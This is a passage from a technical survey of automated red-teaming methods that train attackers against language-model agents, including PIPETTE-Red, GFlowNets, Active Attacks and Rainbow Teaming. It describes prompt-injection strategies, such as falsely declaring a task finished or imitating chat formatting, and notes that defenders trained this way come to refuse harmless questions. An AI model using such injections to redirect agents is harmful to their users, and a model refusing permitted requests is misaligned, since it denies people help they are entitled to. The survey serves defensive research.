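| Embedding distance (higher = more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus added a little variety but lowered the attacker's success rate by ten points. Besides thrillers, the attacker began using documentaries, training courses and security consultants as cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard these as surface changes because each still places the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario, though a finer taxonomy might count some of them as new families. With entropy-flow optimization, the attacker kept using crime novels. The method made only small corrections, of about 12% or less, because the rises and falls in entropy were already nearly balanced while the attacker used one dominant framing.

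A short calculation shows how that can happen. Let Y be the attack and S its family. The text determines the family, so the entropy of the attack splits exactly into two parts:

H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y|S).

H(S) is the uncertainty about which family the attacker will use, and H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about wording within the family. An attack of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 1 nat per token has a total entropy of 100 nats. An even choice among seven families contributes only ln 7 ≈ 1.95 nats of that. The attacker could abandon six families and make up the loss by varying its wording enough to add 0.02 nats per token. Restricting the bonus to the first five tokens makes the choice of family a larger share of the entropy, but the attacker can still earn the bonus within one family, because a request about a novel can begin in many ways.

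### Rewarding new strategies

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a useful reward has to measure strategy or meaning. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a reward for prompt injection. The comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer that Zorz reported comes from the same study. Its attacker, PIPETTE-Red, trains against a frozen agent as follows.

1. **Describe how each success works.** A small language model, the extractor, reads every successful injection and writes one or more records. A record contains a short name for the strategy, the exact words that carry it out, and an explanation of how those words redirect the agent. The explanation leaves out the task, so email addresses and account numbers no longer affect the comparison.

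2. **Learn a dictionary of strategies.** An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector of length 1, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix X. The program then looks for 32 basic vectors, the columns of D, and a table of weights Γ that minimize ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α · Σ|Γ|. The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction of the explanations. The other rewards sparsity, so that each explanation uses only a few basic vectors. A language model names each basic vector after reading the records that best reconstruct it. In one of the resulting strategies, the injection pretends that the current task is finished and resets the agent's instructions. In another, it disguises the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

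3. **Score the next attack.** The extractor describes the new attack, and the program reconstructs each explanation from the dictionary. The five strategies with the largest weights go to a larger language model, the grader, which rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. The program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them over the attack's records. The result is the Explainability Score (ES), which is near 1 for a familiar attack and near 0 for a new one.

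4. **Pay for successful novelty.** The coverage reward is success × (1 − ES), with success equal to 1 or 0. The attacker also keeps its ordinary success reward and earns a small one for following the output format.

5. **Rebuild the dictionary.** Every 25 training steps, the program learns a new dictionary from all the records it kept before, plus those of new successes with an ES below 0.5.

Suppose two injections succeed. One claims that the task is finished, as many earlier attacks did, and has an ES of 0.9, so its coverage reward is 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The other uses a strategy that the dictionary hardly explains and has an ES of 0.2, so its coverage reward is 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. If either attack had failed, its coverage reward would have been 0, so the attacker gains nothing by writing strange text that doesn't work.

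At the next rebuild, the records of the attack with an ES of 0.2 enter the dictionary, and later copies should score near 1 and earn almost nothing. Until then, the attacker can repeat it for the full reward of 0.8, which could mean as many as 1,800 attacks at 72 per step. Keeping the old records is just as important, because a dictionary learned only from recent attacks would no longer cover the claim about the finished task, and the attacker could reuse it to collect the novelty reward again.

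An attack with an ES of 0.6 earns a reward of 0.4 but never enters the dictionary, because its ES is above the threshold of 0.5. The attacker can therefore keep collecting that reward. The threshold keeps near-duplicates from filling the dictionary, and lowering it would exclude more attacks that are partly new. The fixed number of strategies also limits the dictionary's memory, because a record can remain in the data without getting a basic vector of its own.

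### What the coverage curves show

He and colleagues tested whether each attacker's collection of successful attacks came to explain attacks from outside it. They used attacks from ChatInject, which disguises an injection by imitating the formatting that separates speakers in a chat. Every 25 steps, they learned a dictionary from all of an attacker's successes so far and measured the average ES of the ChatInject attacks. A rising average means that the attacker is finding strategies that ChatInject also uses.

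RL-Hammer leveled off at about 0.20 when it trained against Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith stagnated or declined after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE-Red ended near 0.60 and 0.77. It also compromised more of the training tasks than PISmith did, with 71% compared with 69% on Qwen3-4B and 41% compared with 27% on Llama. Defenders trained on its attacks did better against unseen attacks.

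PISmith's curve declines even though a growing collection can't lose a strategy it already contains. He and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks came to dominate the fit, so the dictionary used its 32 vectors for variants of common strategies. The curves therefore measure how evenly strategies are represented as well as how many there are. Both matter for a defender that trains on the collection, but a flat curve does not prove that the attacker stopped finding new strategies.

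The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the coverage reward. PIPETTE-Red practiced on 12 tasks per step with 6 attacks per task, while RL-Hammer and PISmith practiced on 4 tasks per step with 32 and 16 attacks per task, respectively. He and colleagues also first taught PIPETTE-Red its output format using some simple prewritten injections, including one that poses as a system message, much as ChatInject does. They ran the other two tools from their released code, so those tools probably didn't get this initial training. Running PIPETTE-Red with the coverage weight set to zero would show how much the reward contributes. Coverage curves for several unseen families would also help show this, since one attack can only show coverage in one direction.

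### Relying on the extractor and the grader

The coverage reward is harder to inflate with capital letters than a reward based on word overlap, but it depends on two language models. The extractor has only 1.7 billion parameters and the grader has 14 billion, and He and colleagues did not check the grader's scores against human labels.

Small differences in the grader's judgment can change the reward substantially. The grader splits an attack's strategy into components, gives critical ones a weight of 2 and others a weight of 1, and computes the share of the total weight that known strategies cover. Suppose known strategies cover three critical components of an attack but not a fourth, which the grader labels minor. Coverage is 6/7 = 0.86, which earns a rating of 4, an ES of 0.75 and a coverage reward of 0.25. If the grader labels the fourth component critical, coverage is 6/8 = 0.75, which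 earns a rating of 3, reduced to 2 because a critical component is uncovered. The ES is then 0.25 and the reward is 0.75, three times as high.

The attacker could also pad its attacks in a subtler way. ES is averaged over all the strategies that the extractor finds in an attack. An attacker could keep its one reliable strategy, with an ES of 1, and add three useless ones that the dictionary doesn't explain, each with an ES of 0. The average would be 0.25 and the reward 0.75, even though the attack succeeded only because of the old strategy. A developer could check for this by deleting the added strategies and running the attack again. If it still succeeds, they shouldn't be rewarded. This requires an extra run of the agent for each attack tested, so it may be practical only for a sample.

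The extractor and grader are also exposed to prompt injection, because both read text from a model trained to write effective injections, and a low rating from the grader raises that model's reward. The extractor is told to treat the injection as untrusted data and ignore any commands in it, but prompt injections defeat this kind of instruction. He and colleagues report no case of an attack manipulating either the extractor or the grader. It would still be sensible to have a person read the attacks with the highest coverage rewards and to score some of them with a second grader that the attacker never trained against.

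### Choosing the weight

Hong and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the weight of the novelty reward, which may need tuning for each model or task. A simple example shows why, and also why it helps to reward novelty only when the attack succeeds. Suppose the attacker has three tricks. A succeeds 60% of the time, B 50% and C never. Let the novelty of a trick be 1 minus its share of the attacker's recent output, and let the attacker shift toward whichever trick gets the most reward until all the tricks it uses get the same reward. The table shows the resulting mix of tricks for different novelty weights λ.

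| λ | Novelty paid for every attack: A / B / C | Novelty paid for successes only: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% / 40% / 0% | 73% / 27% / 0% |
| 2 | 45% / 40% / 15% | 59% / 41% / 0% |

A weight of 0.1 has no effect, because the bonus can't exceed A's ten-point advantage. If every attack can earn the bonus, then at a weight of 2, 15% of the attacker's output uses a trick that never works. Restricting the bonus to successful attacks makes a large weight much safer, although the attacker then needs a larger one to reach the same balance between A and B. Real attackers have far more than three tricks and don't know the success rates in advance, so some failed attacks may be worthwhile early in training.

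PIPETTE-Red normalizes each reward separately, as AdvGRPO does, so the weight has a different meaning. Suppose that in a group of six attacks, the two from the earlier example succeed and the other four fail. The success reward gives each success an advantage of +1.41 and each failure −0.71. The coverage rewards are 0.1 for the familiar attack, 0.8 for the new one and 0 for each failure, which normalize to −0.17, +2.22 and −0.51. With He and colleagues' weights of 1 for success and 0.5 for coverage, the familiar attack gets +1.33, the new one +2.52 and each failure −0.96. (A final step rescales these over the batch.) The familiar attack still gains probability, but about half as much as the new one.

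The balance changes when all six attacks succeed, because the success reward then has no effect and only coverage affects the advantages. If five attacks have an ES of 0.9 and one has 0.2, the weighted advantages are −0.22 for each familiar attack and +1.12 for the new one, so the attacker starts to move away from its usual attack. But as with AdvGRPO's prompt scores, small differences can have large effects. If the five had an ES of 0.95 and the sixth 0.90, the sixth would still get +1.12. Once an attacker succeeds reliably with its usual attack, random variation in the grader's ratings can therefore count as much as a real discovery. A developer could reduce this problem by ignoring coverage in groups where ES barely varies.

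No formula gives the right weight for the novelty reward in advance. A practical approach is to try a few values on short runs and keep the smallest one that stops attacks from concentrating in fewer families while keeping the success rate acceptable. Each family's share of attacks should be calculated from labels that aren't used in the reward, because RL-Hammer's scores show that a measure is a poor guide to variety once the attacker has trained on it.

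### When the defender is also learning

All of these attackers trained against a fixed target. He and colleagues train the defender afterwards, in a single pass, and leave alternating rounds to future work. One difficulty they expect is that a hardened defender may block so many attacks that the attacker has too few successes to learn from. A coverage reward given only for successful attacks would then vanish along with the success reward. Starting the second round from the trained attacker instead of a fresh one might help, but the trained attacker would mostly try strategies that the defender has just learned to resist.

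Co-training also changes which attacks are worth finding, because the defender can forget how to resist an old strategy. An attack that exposes this lapse is valuable, but PIPETTE-Red would reward it only for succeeding, not for novelty. A novelty reward is therefore not a substitute for replaying past failures.

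## Sampling attacks in proportion to reward and patching between rounds

A novelty reward is meant to offset the tendency of reward maximization to reduce diversity. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) replace reward maximization by training the attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. An attack with half the reward of another should then appear half as often instead of disappearing.

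### The trajectory-balance loss

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, brought this method to red teaming. Their attacker learns by minimizing the trajectory-balance loss

L(y) = (log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))².

Here π(y) is the probability that the attacker writes y, R(y) is its reward, which must be positive, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. The loss is zero for every attack only when π(y) = R(y)/Z. There are too many possible attacks to compute Z directly, so the training program learns log Z as an extra parameter.

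Suppose only three attacks exist, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, so that Z = 10.

| Attack | Reward | Target share | Current share | log Z + log π − log R | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 80% | +0.29 | 0.08 |
| B | 3 | 30% | 15% | −0.69 | 0.48 |
| C | 1 | 10% | 5% | −0.69 | 0.48 |

Training lowers the probability of A and raises the other two. Plain reward maximization would move the attacker to 100% A.

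*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead achieves proportional sampling by dividing each reward by the probability of the output that earned it. At the current shares, A would earn 6/0.8 = 7.5 per attempt, while B and C would each earn 20. At the target shares, all three would earn 10, so training would not push the attacker toward any one of them.

### The same target as a KL penalty

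The reward that Lee and colleagues use has two factors:

R(y) = p(y)^(1/β) · π_ref(y)^(1/γ).

The first factor depends on p(y), the judge's probability that the defender's reply is harmful, averaged on a log scale over five replies. The second factor keeps attacks close to natural language. With their setting of γ = 1, the target is the KL-regularized optimum from earlier sections, with log p(y) as the reward. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same target. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the KL-penalized objective equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z, where π* is that optimum. Since Z does not depend on the attacker, maximizing the objective means moving the attacker toward π*.

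Even the updates can coincide. The gradient of the trajectory-balance loss is 2(log Z + log π − log R)∇log π. If every training attack comes from the current attacker, ∇log π averages to zero, so the log Z term drops out. With R = π_ref · exp(r/β), what remains is

−(2/β) · (r − β log(π/π_ref)) · ∇log π.

A step that reduces the loss is therefore, on average, a multiple of an ordinary KL-penalized step. GRPO handles the penalty differently and converges to a different solution. If a GFlowNet attacker stays more diverse than one trained with a KL penalty, the reason must be the temperature β, the attacks it trains on, or the path training takes.

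### Temperature and replay

Sampling in proportion to reward can still strongly favor high-reward attacks. Lee and colleagues set β = 0.1, which raises the judge's probability p to the tenth power. An attack with p = 0.9 then has 3.2 times the weight of one with p = 0.8 and 357 times the weight of one with p = 0.5, if the attacks are equally natural. At β = 1, the second ratio would be 1.8. When Lee and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1, the GFlowNet attacker lost either much of its variety or much of its success. Dymetman's toy model also lost variety as β fell.

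Replay lets the attacker learn again from attacks it found earlier, though it can't help with attacks it never found. The trajectory-balance loss has the same minimum wherever the attacks come from, so Lee and colleagues draw about half of each batch from a store of earlier attacks. They sample the rest from the current attacker, often with its randomness turned up or down. If C's share in the example falls to 0.1%, an attacker that trains only on its own output would see C about once in 1,000 attempts. When C is drawn from the store, its loss is (ln 0.01)² ≈ 21, which pushes its probability up strongly.

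The direct evidence for replay is modest. Bartoldson and colleagues built a faster system in which many copies of the attacker fill one shared store while a separate process trains on it. With a Llama attacker, enlarging the store from 130,000 to 150,000 attacks raised embedding distance from 0.35 to 0.37 and lowered success from 98.1% to 94.8%. With a GPT-2 attacker, using 64 graphics processors instead of 4 raised the distance from 0.42 to 0.49, but the original, slower GFlowNet reached 0.65 at about the same success rate.

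### Retraining on the collected attacks

GFlowNet training alone worked poorly against defenders with safety training. Only 11.6% of the attacks succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They kept every first-stage attack that scored above 0.7 with the judge and was natural enough, reset the attacker to its starting weights, and trained it to imitate the attacks they had kept. This raised the success rate to 85.2%. In a similar run against a Llama 2 model, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second took two.

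The second stage gives every stored attack equal weight, so the finished attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward. Its output instead reflects which attacks the first stage found, which also makes the attacker much less sensitive to β. The GFlowNet may therefore be useful mainly for collecting attacks. Against the Llama 2 model, it collected 9,021 attacks that passed the filter, while an attacker trained with a novelty reward collected none.

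Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-stage method with newer models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. The attacker's success rate rose from 8% before the two stages to 79% after them. Its attacks also became more varied, with their average similarity falling from 0.62 to 0.54, though Ozcam and colleagues regard the remaining similarity as a weakness.

To test how well the attacks work as training data, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse attacks, each on 1,024 attacks from a different method. The copy trained on the two-stage attacks failed on 3.75% of new attacks from the two-stage attacker, while the other five failed on 81% to 92%. This test favors the two-stage copy because it was trained on attacks from the same source. On more independent attacks, written by a model that had only seen a few examples, the two-stage copy failed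 1.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 19% for four of the others.

However, variety may not be the cause. In four of the five competing training sets, most attacks did not work on the original model, so the defender was mostly practicing refusals it already gave. The fifth set came from plain reward maximization and consisted almost entirely of one prompt. Two columns of the test also don't distinguish the copies, because no copy failed on any attack from plain reward maximization or from the attacker with the novelty reward, whose attacks had not worked in the first place.

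### Removing the normalizing constant

The learned estimate of Z can mislead the attacker. If the three shares in the example were already correct but the estimate of Z was 20 instead of 10, every attack would have a difference of +0.69. Training would then lower the probability of each attack it saw, although none was too common. Stable-GFlowNet, the method of Kwon and colleagues, avoids this by comparing attacks in pairs:

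L(y₁, y₂) = [log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]².

Z cancels. A is currently 5.33 times as likely as B but has only twice the reward, so their loss is (ln 5.33 − ln 2)² ≈ 0.96.

The minimum is the same as before. Let f(y) = log π(y) − log R(y). The loss for a pair is (f(y₁) − f(y₂))², and its average over independent pairs is twice the variance of f. The average is zero only if f is constant, so π is a constant multiple of R, and the constant is 1/Z because probabilities must sum to 1.

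Two further changes deal with noisy rewards. The program skips pairs whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold, since such differences may be due to chance. It also replaces the factor π_ref with a penalty on any attack whose seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. This rules out gibberish without favoring the most ordinary phrasing. The table shows how many unique attacks Kwon and colleagues found among 1,024 attempts with each loss, before they added the threshold for pairs.

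| Reward | Learned Z | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's score times π_ref | 14 | 20 |
| Judge's score with the gibberish filter | 67 | 108 |

Most of the gain came from changing the target. Replacing π_ref with the filter while keeping the learned Z raised the count from 14 to 67, whereas the pairwise loss alone raised it only to 20. With the filter, the target is no longer the KL-regularized optimum, so this attacker is free to use phrasings that the starting model rarely produced.

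The pairwise form adds little. Kwon and colleagues also replaced log Z with an average over the batch, much as Bartoldson and colleagues had done, and got 106 unique attacks and 91.4% success, compared with 108 and 82.9% for the pairwise loss. The pairwise loss equals twice the batch-average loss when averaged over all pairs in a batch, so the gap in success must come from chance or implementation details. Skipping the noisy pairs raised the pairwise figures to 121 and 92.2%, but the gain of 13 unique attacks is the same size as the spread between runs in the main experiment.

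Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the defender on each method's attacks and tested every copy against every method. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Attacks from | Original defender | Trained on GFlowNet attacks | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.8 | 4.7 | 0.03 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6 | 22.5 | 0.75 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
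| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Many of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks got past the GFlowNet defender, but not many of GFlowNet's got past the Stable-GFlowNet defender. The attacks still worked when a different judge, ShieldGemma, scored them, so they did not merely exploit the judge used in training. Jailbreak-R1 is the most independent test because it is a larger attacker, trained by other researchers, that wraps requests in long scenarios. Of its 1,024 attacks, 75 got past the original defender, about 30 got past the GFlowNet defender, and about 6 got past the Stable-GFlowNet defender. This is encouraging, but the counts are small. The two defenders did equally well against Rainbow Teaming, which keeps an archive of attacks.

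### Patching the defender between rounds

Yun and colleagues found that even a GFlowNet attacker settles on whatever is easiest to find. Their method, Active Attacks, removes those rewards by training the defender during the search:

1. Train an attacker with the trajectory-balance loss and replay for 1,000 steps, and save every attack that the judge scores above a threshold.
2. Have the defender write a refusal to each saved attack, then fine-tune the defender on these pairs.
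3. Return the attacker to its starting weights and empty its replay store, but keep the saved attacks.
4. Repeat until the fifth attacker has finished.
5. Train one last attacker to imitate the attacks saved in all rounds, and fine-tune the final defender on 1,024 of its attacks.

In the three-attack example, suppose the patch lowers A's reward from 6 to almost 0. The target shares become about 75% for B and 25% for C. The old attacker would still write A most of the time, and its store would still list A with a reward of 6, so both could lead the search back to an attack that no longer works. Resetting the attacker and its store prevents this. The last step, like replaying past failures, helps keep the defender from forgetting old attacks.

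Each patch is much stronger than the defender updates in Tava's runs. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, a defender fine-tuned on GFlowNet attacks blocked about 98% of further attacks from the same attacker. Each attacker can still be narrow, since the variety comes from combining five attackers. Patching also produced stronger attackers when Yun and colleagues added it to plain reward maximization and to a novelty reward, so its benefit does not depend on GFlowNets.

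Fine-tuning the defender took 1 hour 18 minutes, which added 5.8% to the 22 hours 34 minutes spent training the attacker.

### Checking the defense rates

Yun and colleagues report that defenders trained on GFlowNet attacks had an average defense rate (the share of attacks that fail) of 91.0%, and 99.7% with patching. The averages cover four small defenders and six sets of attacks.

| Attacks from | No extra training | Trained on GFlowNet attacks | Trained on Active Attacks |
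|---|---|---|---|
| Model prompted with examples | 98.1 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Model fine-tuned on public attacks | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Reward maximization | 7.9 | 93.4 | 100 |
| Novelty reward | 18.5 | 83.6 | 99.3 |
| GFlowNet | 3.5 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| Active Attacks | 11.3 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| **Average** | **39.6** | **91.0** | **99.7** |

Each average includes the method's own attacks and two sets that the defenders blocked almost completely before any training. The advantage remains when these are left out, with averages of 88.5% and 99.6% on the two sets that neither method produced and that worked on the original defenders.

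That 11-point gap depends on few runs, though. The spreads between seeds imply that most of the GFlowNet defenders' losses to the novelty-reward attacker came from two of twelve runs, in which the defenders blocked almost no attacks. An attacker that writes nearly the same prompt every time tends to succeed with all of its attacks or none.

In the cross-attack test, Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on GFlowNet attacks, and GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on Active Attacks. Yun and colleagues describe this as a more than 400-fold gain, but the ratio is unreliable because the lower rate is about two successes in 3,072 attempts. Both rates are for one defender model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the 31.28% has a spread of 25.5 points between seeds. Averaged over all four defender models, the rates are 28.1% and 0.24%.

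The two directions also test different things. The first round of Active Attacks is ordinary GFlowNet training against the original defender, so its collection should already contain the kinds of attack that GFlowNet finds. The 0.07% therefore doesn't test unseen attacks. The 28.1% is more informative because it shows that later rounds found attacks that a single long run had missed.

Fine-tuning on attacks collected against the 1.5-billion-parameter model also helped protect nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters, which then blocked 97.5% to 99.4% of the attacks in the same six sets. After fine-tuning on GFlowNet attacks instead, the nine models blocked 56% to 99.7%, and five of them did slightly worse than after fine-tuning on attacks from a model trained only on examples. Those differences are mostly within the spread between runs, but they suggest that an attack set that works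 very well on one model can be poor training data for another.

### Direct requests and unseen families

These high defense rates are weak evidence that the defenders would block new attack families. All six attackers in the study by Yun and colleagues use the same base model, and Llama Guard 2 scores them all. No attack is longer than 20 tokens, which leaves little room for a backstory or role play. Most of the printed attacks are undisguised, so a defender could block nearly all of them by refusing short questions on sensitive subjects.

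The training data could encourage that kind of refusal. One of the successful attacks that Yun and colleagues print is a question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the judge classed as specialized advice. Another is a request for a US senator's phone number, which the defender answered by pointing to the senator's official website. The defender learns to refuse such questions, and the fine-tuning data include no harmless requests with helpful answers to balance them. The reported checks on usefulness are general benchmarks, such as school science questions and grade-school math, and scores on these hardly changed. Lee and colleagues used similar benchmarks, and Kwon and colleagues used only MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal, so the checks after every round should include XSTest and the harmless requests from WildJailbreak.

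Patching would work with a jailbreak attacker too, but retraining the attacker after each reset could eventually take a lot of compute. Each new attacker starts without its predecessor's skill and faces a stronger defender. In these experiments, 1,000 steps were enough for a fresh attacker to find something new against small models, but it might have no successes to learn from against a well-defended one. The developer could then start each attacker from a broad set of example attacks, as *MAGIC* does, instead of from the last attacker's weights.

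## Keeping an archive of different attacks

Active Attacks can reset its attacker every round because it keeps the attacks that earlier attackers found. An archive goes further by storing the best example of each kind of attack. An attack that works 60% of the time then can't displace one that works 50% of the time if the two are different kinds. Researchers call this approach quality-diversity search, and most versions for language models are based on the MAP-Elites algorithm.

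### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed the algorithm for problems such as finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. To use it for attacks, a developer chooses descriptors, which are the features along which attacks should differ, and divides each into a few values. Every combination of values is a cell. After placing some starting attacks in their cells, the program repeats three steps:

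1. Pick a stored attack at random and mutate it, or combine it with another.
2. Try the new attack on the defender, have the judge score the result, and work out which cell the attack belongs to.
3. Store the attack if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the descriptors are topic (fraud, malware or privacy) and method (role play, false authority or translation), which gives a 3 by 3 grid. The archive starts with a role-play attack about fraud that scores 0.3, a false-authority attack about malware that scores 0.2, and a translation attack about privacy that scores 0.4. Coverage is the share of cells that hold an attack, and QD-Score is the sum of the stored scores.

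| New attack | Score | Occupant's score | Result | Coverage | QD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 3/9 = 33% | 0.90 |
| Malware, role play | 0.50 | empty | stored | 4/9 = 44% | 1.40 |
| Fraud, role play | 0.70 | 0.30 | replaces occupant | 44% | 1.80 |
| Fraud, role play | 0.60 | 0.70 | discarded | 44% | 1.80 |
| Malware, translation | 0.05 | empty | stored | 5/9 = 56% | 1.85 |

The program discards the attack that scores 0.60, even though it scores higher than any attack in the other cells and may tell a completely different story from the attack already in its own cell. It keeps the attack that scores 0.05, which raises coverage by 11 percentage points but barely works. A developer should therefore also report the share of cells whose attack succeeds, which is only 2/9 here with a threshold of 0.5.

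Searching all cells together has an advantage over searching each separately, because an attack stored in one cell can be a good starting point for another. For instance, the search could find the role-play attack on malware by adapting the one on fraud.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of search to attacks on language models. Its grid has ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The program picks a stored prompt at random and a target cell, favoring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model then rewrites the prompt twice, once for the new category and once for the new style. The program drops the result if its wording is too close to the stored prompt's. Otherwise the defender answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the defender's answer to the cell's current attack. Comparing pairs avoids a problem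 with fixed scales, on which an attack with the top score can never be replaced.

After 2,000 iterations against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked. Samvelyan and colleagues then built 15 such archives, fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it in three ways. One test used PAIR, an existing tool that has a language model repeatedly revise a prompt for one request.

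| Test | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from the other three archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search against the fine-tuned model | 92% | 39% |

The new search is the most informative test because it could adapt to the fine-tuned model. The three held-out archives came from the same search against the same original model as the training prompts, so they probably contained similar prompts. The new search also covered the same kinds of cell, and the model had trained on examples of every style, so the 39% comes from new attacks in familiar styles.

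Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and fine-tuning to help more, but they did not test this. Their fine-tuning data contained no harmless requests. Scores on math and general knowledge hardly changed, and a reward model's rating of helpfulness fell only from 0.518 to 0.513, but none of these checks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Training attackers with an archive

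Rainbow Teaming produces a list of prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* also produces trained attackers that can write more of them. Its grid combines 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, for 154 cells, and four attackers divide the styles among themselves. At each step, an attacker receives a category c and a style s, writes an attack x, and earns

r(c, s, x) = P(category is c) · P(style is s) · P(reply is unsafe),

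averaged over the defender's replies. Judge models supply all three probabilities. Suppose an attack has a 0.9 probability of drawing an unsafe reply and a 0.8 probability of belonging to the requested category. If the style judge gives the requested style a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.65. If the attacker falls back on its favorite trick and the style judge gives only 0.1, the reward is 0.07.

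The archive is the replay store. Each cell holds several attacks, and when a cell is full, a new attack replaces the weakest one. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker the styles it already produces most often. The attackers train with the GFlowNet loss.

The table shows the results against Llama-3.1-8B. The last column divides QD-Score by the number of filled cells.

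| Method | Coverage | QD-Score | Average score per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| Reward maximization | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

The trained attackers hardly differ in the average quality of their stored attacks, so the advantage in QD-Score comes from filling more cells. The new method fills more partly because it alone trained its attackers to produce a requested category and style. Even before reinforcement learning, naming the cell in the instructions raised a fine-tuned attacker's coverage from 60% to 75%. When a model not used in training relabeled the styles, the QD-Scores fell to 96.2 for the new method and 71.7 for the GFlowNet, so the ranking does not depend on one style judge, although both judges used the same list of styles.

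Rainbow Teaming stores each prompt in the grid cell it was written for, without checking that the rewrite has the intended style. When judge models labeled the finished prompts in this comparison, Rainbow Teaming covered only 40% to 66% of the grid across three defenders, which points to a weakness in how it fills the grid. The grid and models differed from those in the original work, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

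These experiments compare attackers only. Whether a defender trained on the fuller archive would resist more new attacks is still open.

### Evolving strategies instead of text

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) mutates a short description of the attack rather than its text. The description names a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding (such as a simple cipher) and a persona, and a program uses templates to turn it into a prompt. Changing one entry always gives another readable attack, whereas a search that mutates text can spend much of its effort on rewording. A safety team can also see immediately which combination worked.

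The search filled 36 of the 216 cells in a grid of strategy, encoding and prompt length, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. Some cells were probably impossible to fill, because the underlying request never changed and the template and encoding largely determined the length. The search space was also small. Six strategies and six encodings make 36 pairs, so 30 generations of 30 attacks could have tried each pair 25 times. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a program can move directly from cell to cell, because it can try them all.

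The scoring also limited the search. A program scored replies by looking for refusal phrases, and it gave ambiguous replies 0.4. Every strategy reached exactly 0.4 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the search had no basis for preferring one mutation over another. A judge that compared replies in pairs might have found differences among them.

Templates limit the search to strategies the developer already knows. The search can find an unexpected combination of them, such as a hypothetical scenario with a cipher, but not a new attack family.

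### Forming species without a grid

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaces fixed cells with species, which are groups of similar prompts formed as the search proceeds. The program chooses parents by species. The paper compares embedding distance with a language model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other as measures of similarity. It also compares two grouping rules. The leader rule adds a prompt to a species if it is close enough to the species' best member, and the neighbor rule adds it if it is close to members in a dense part of the species.

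The neighbor rule can form chains. If prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can end up in one species even though A and C have little in common. In a test on 3,139 stored prompts, this happened often with the implication measure, where 81% of the grouped prompts were off the main topic of their species, compared with 1.7% with embeddings.

Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. The table gives medians.

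| Similarity measure and grouping rule | Species | Average score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding, neighbor | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, neighbor | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | 0.60 |

The runs varied too much to show that one grouping rule finds stronger attacks. The number of species is a poor measure of success, since the search with two species tied for the best score. But that search's strongest prompts were concentrated on a few topics, and about half of those scoring above 0.9 descended from a single request about attacking databases. With embeddings and the neighbor rule, a total of 21 species across the ten runs scored above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. In every configuration, the 50 best prompts became more alike as the search went on.

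An archive without a grid therefore still needs a definition of what counts as different, which is set by the choice of similarity measure. Both measures here compare the content of prompts, which mostly reflects their topic. The learned dictionary in PIPETTE-Red is more promising for finding new attack methods because it compares explanations of how attacks work.

### What a full grid can hide

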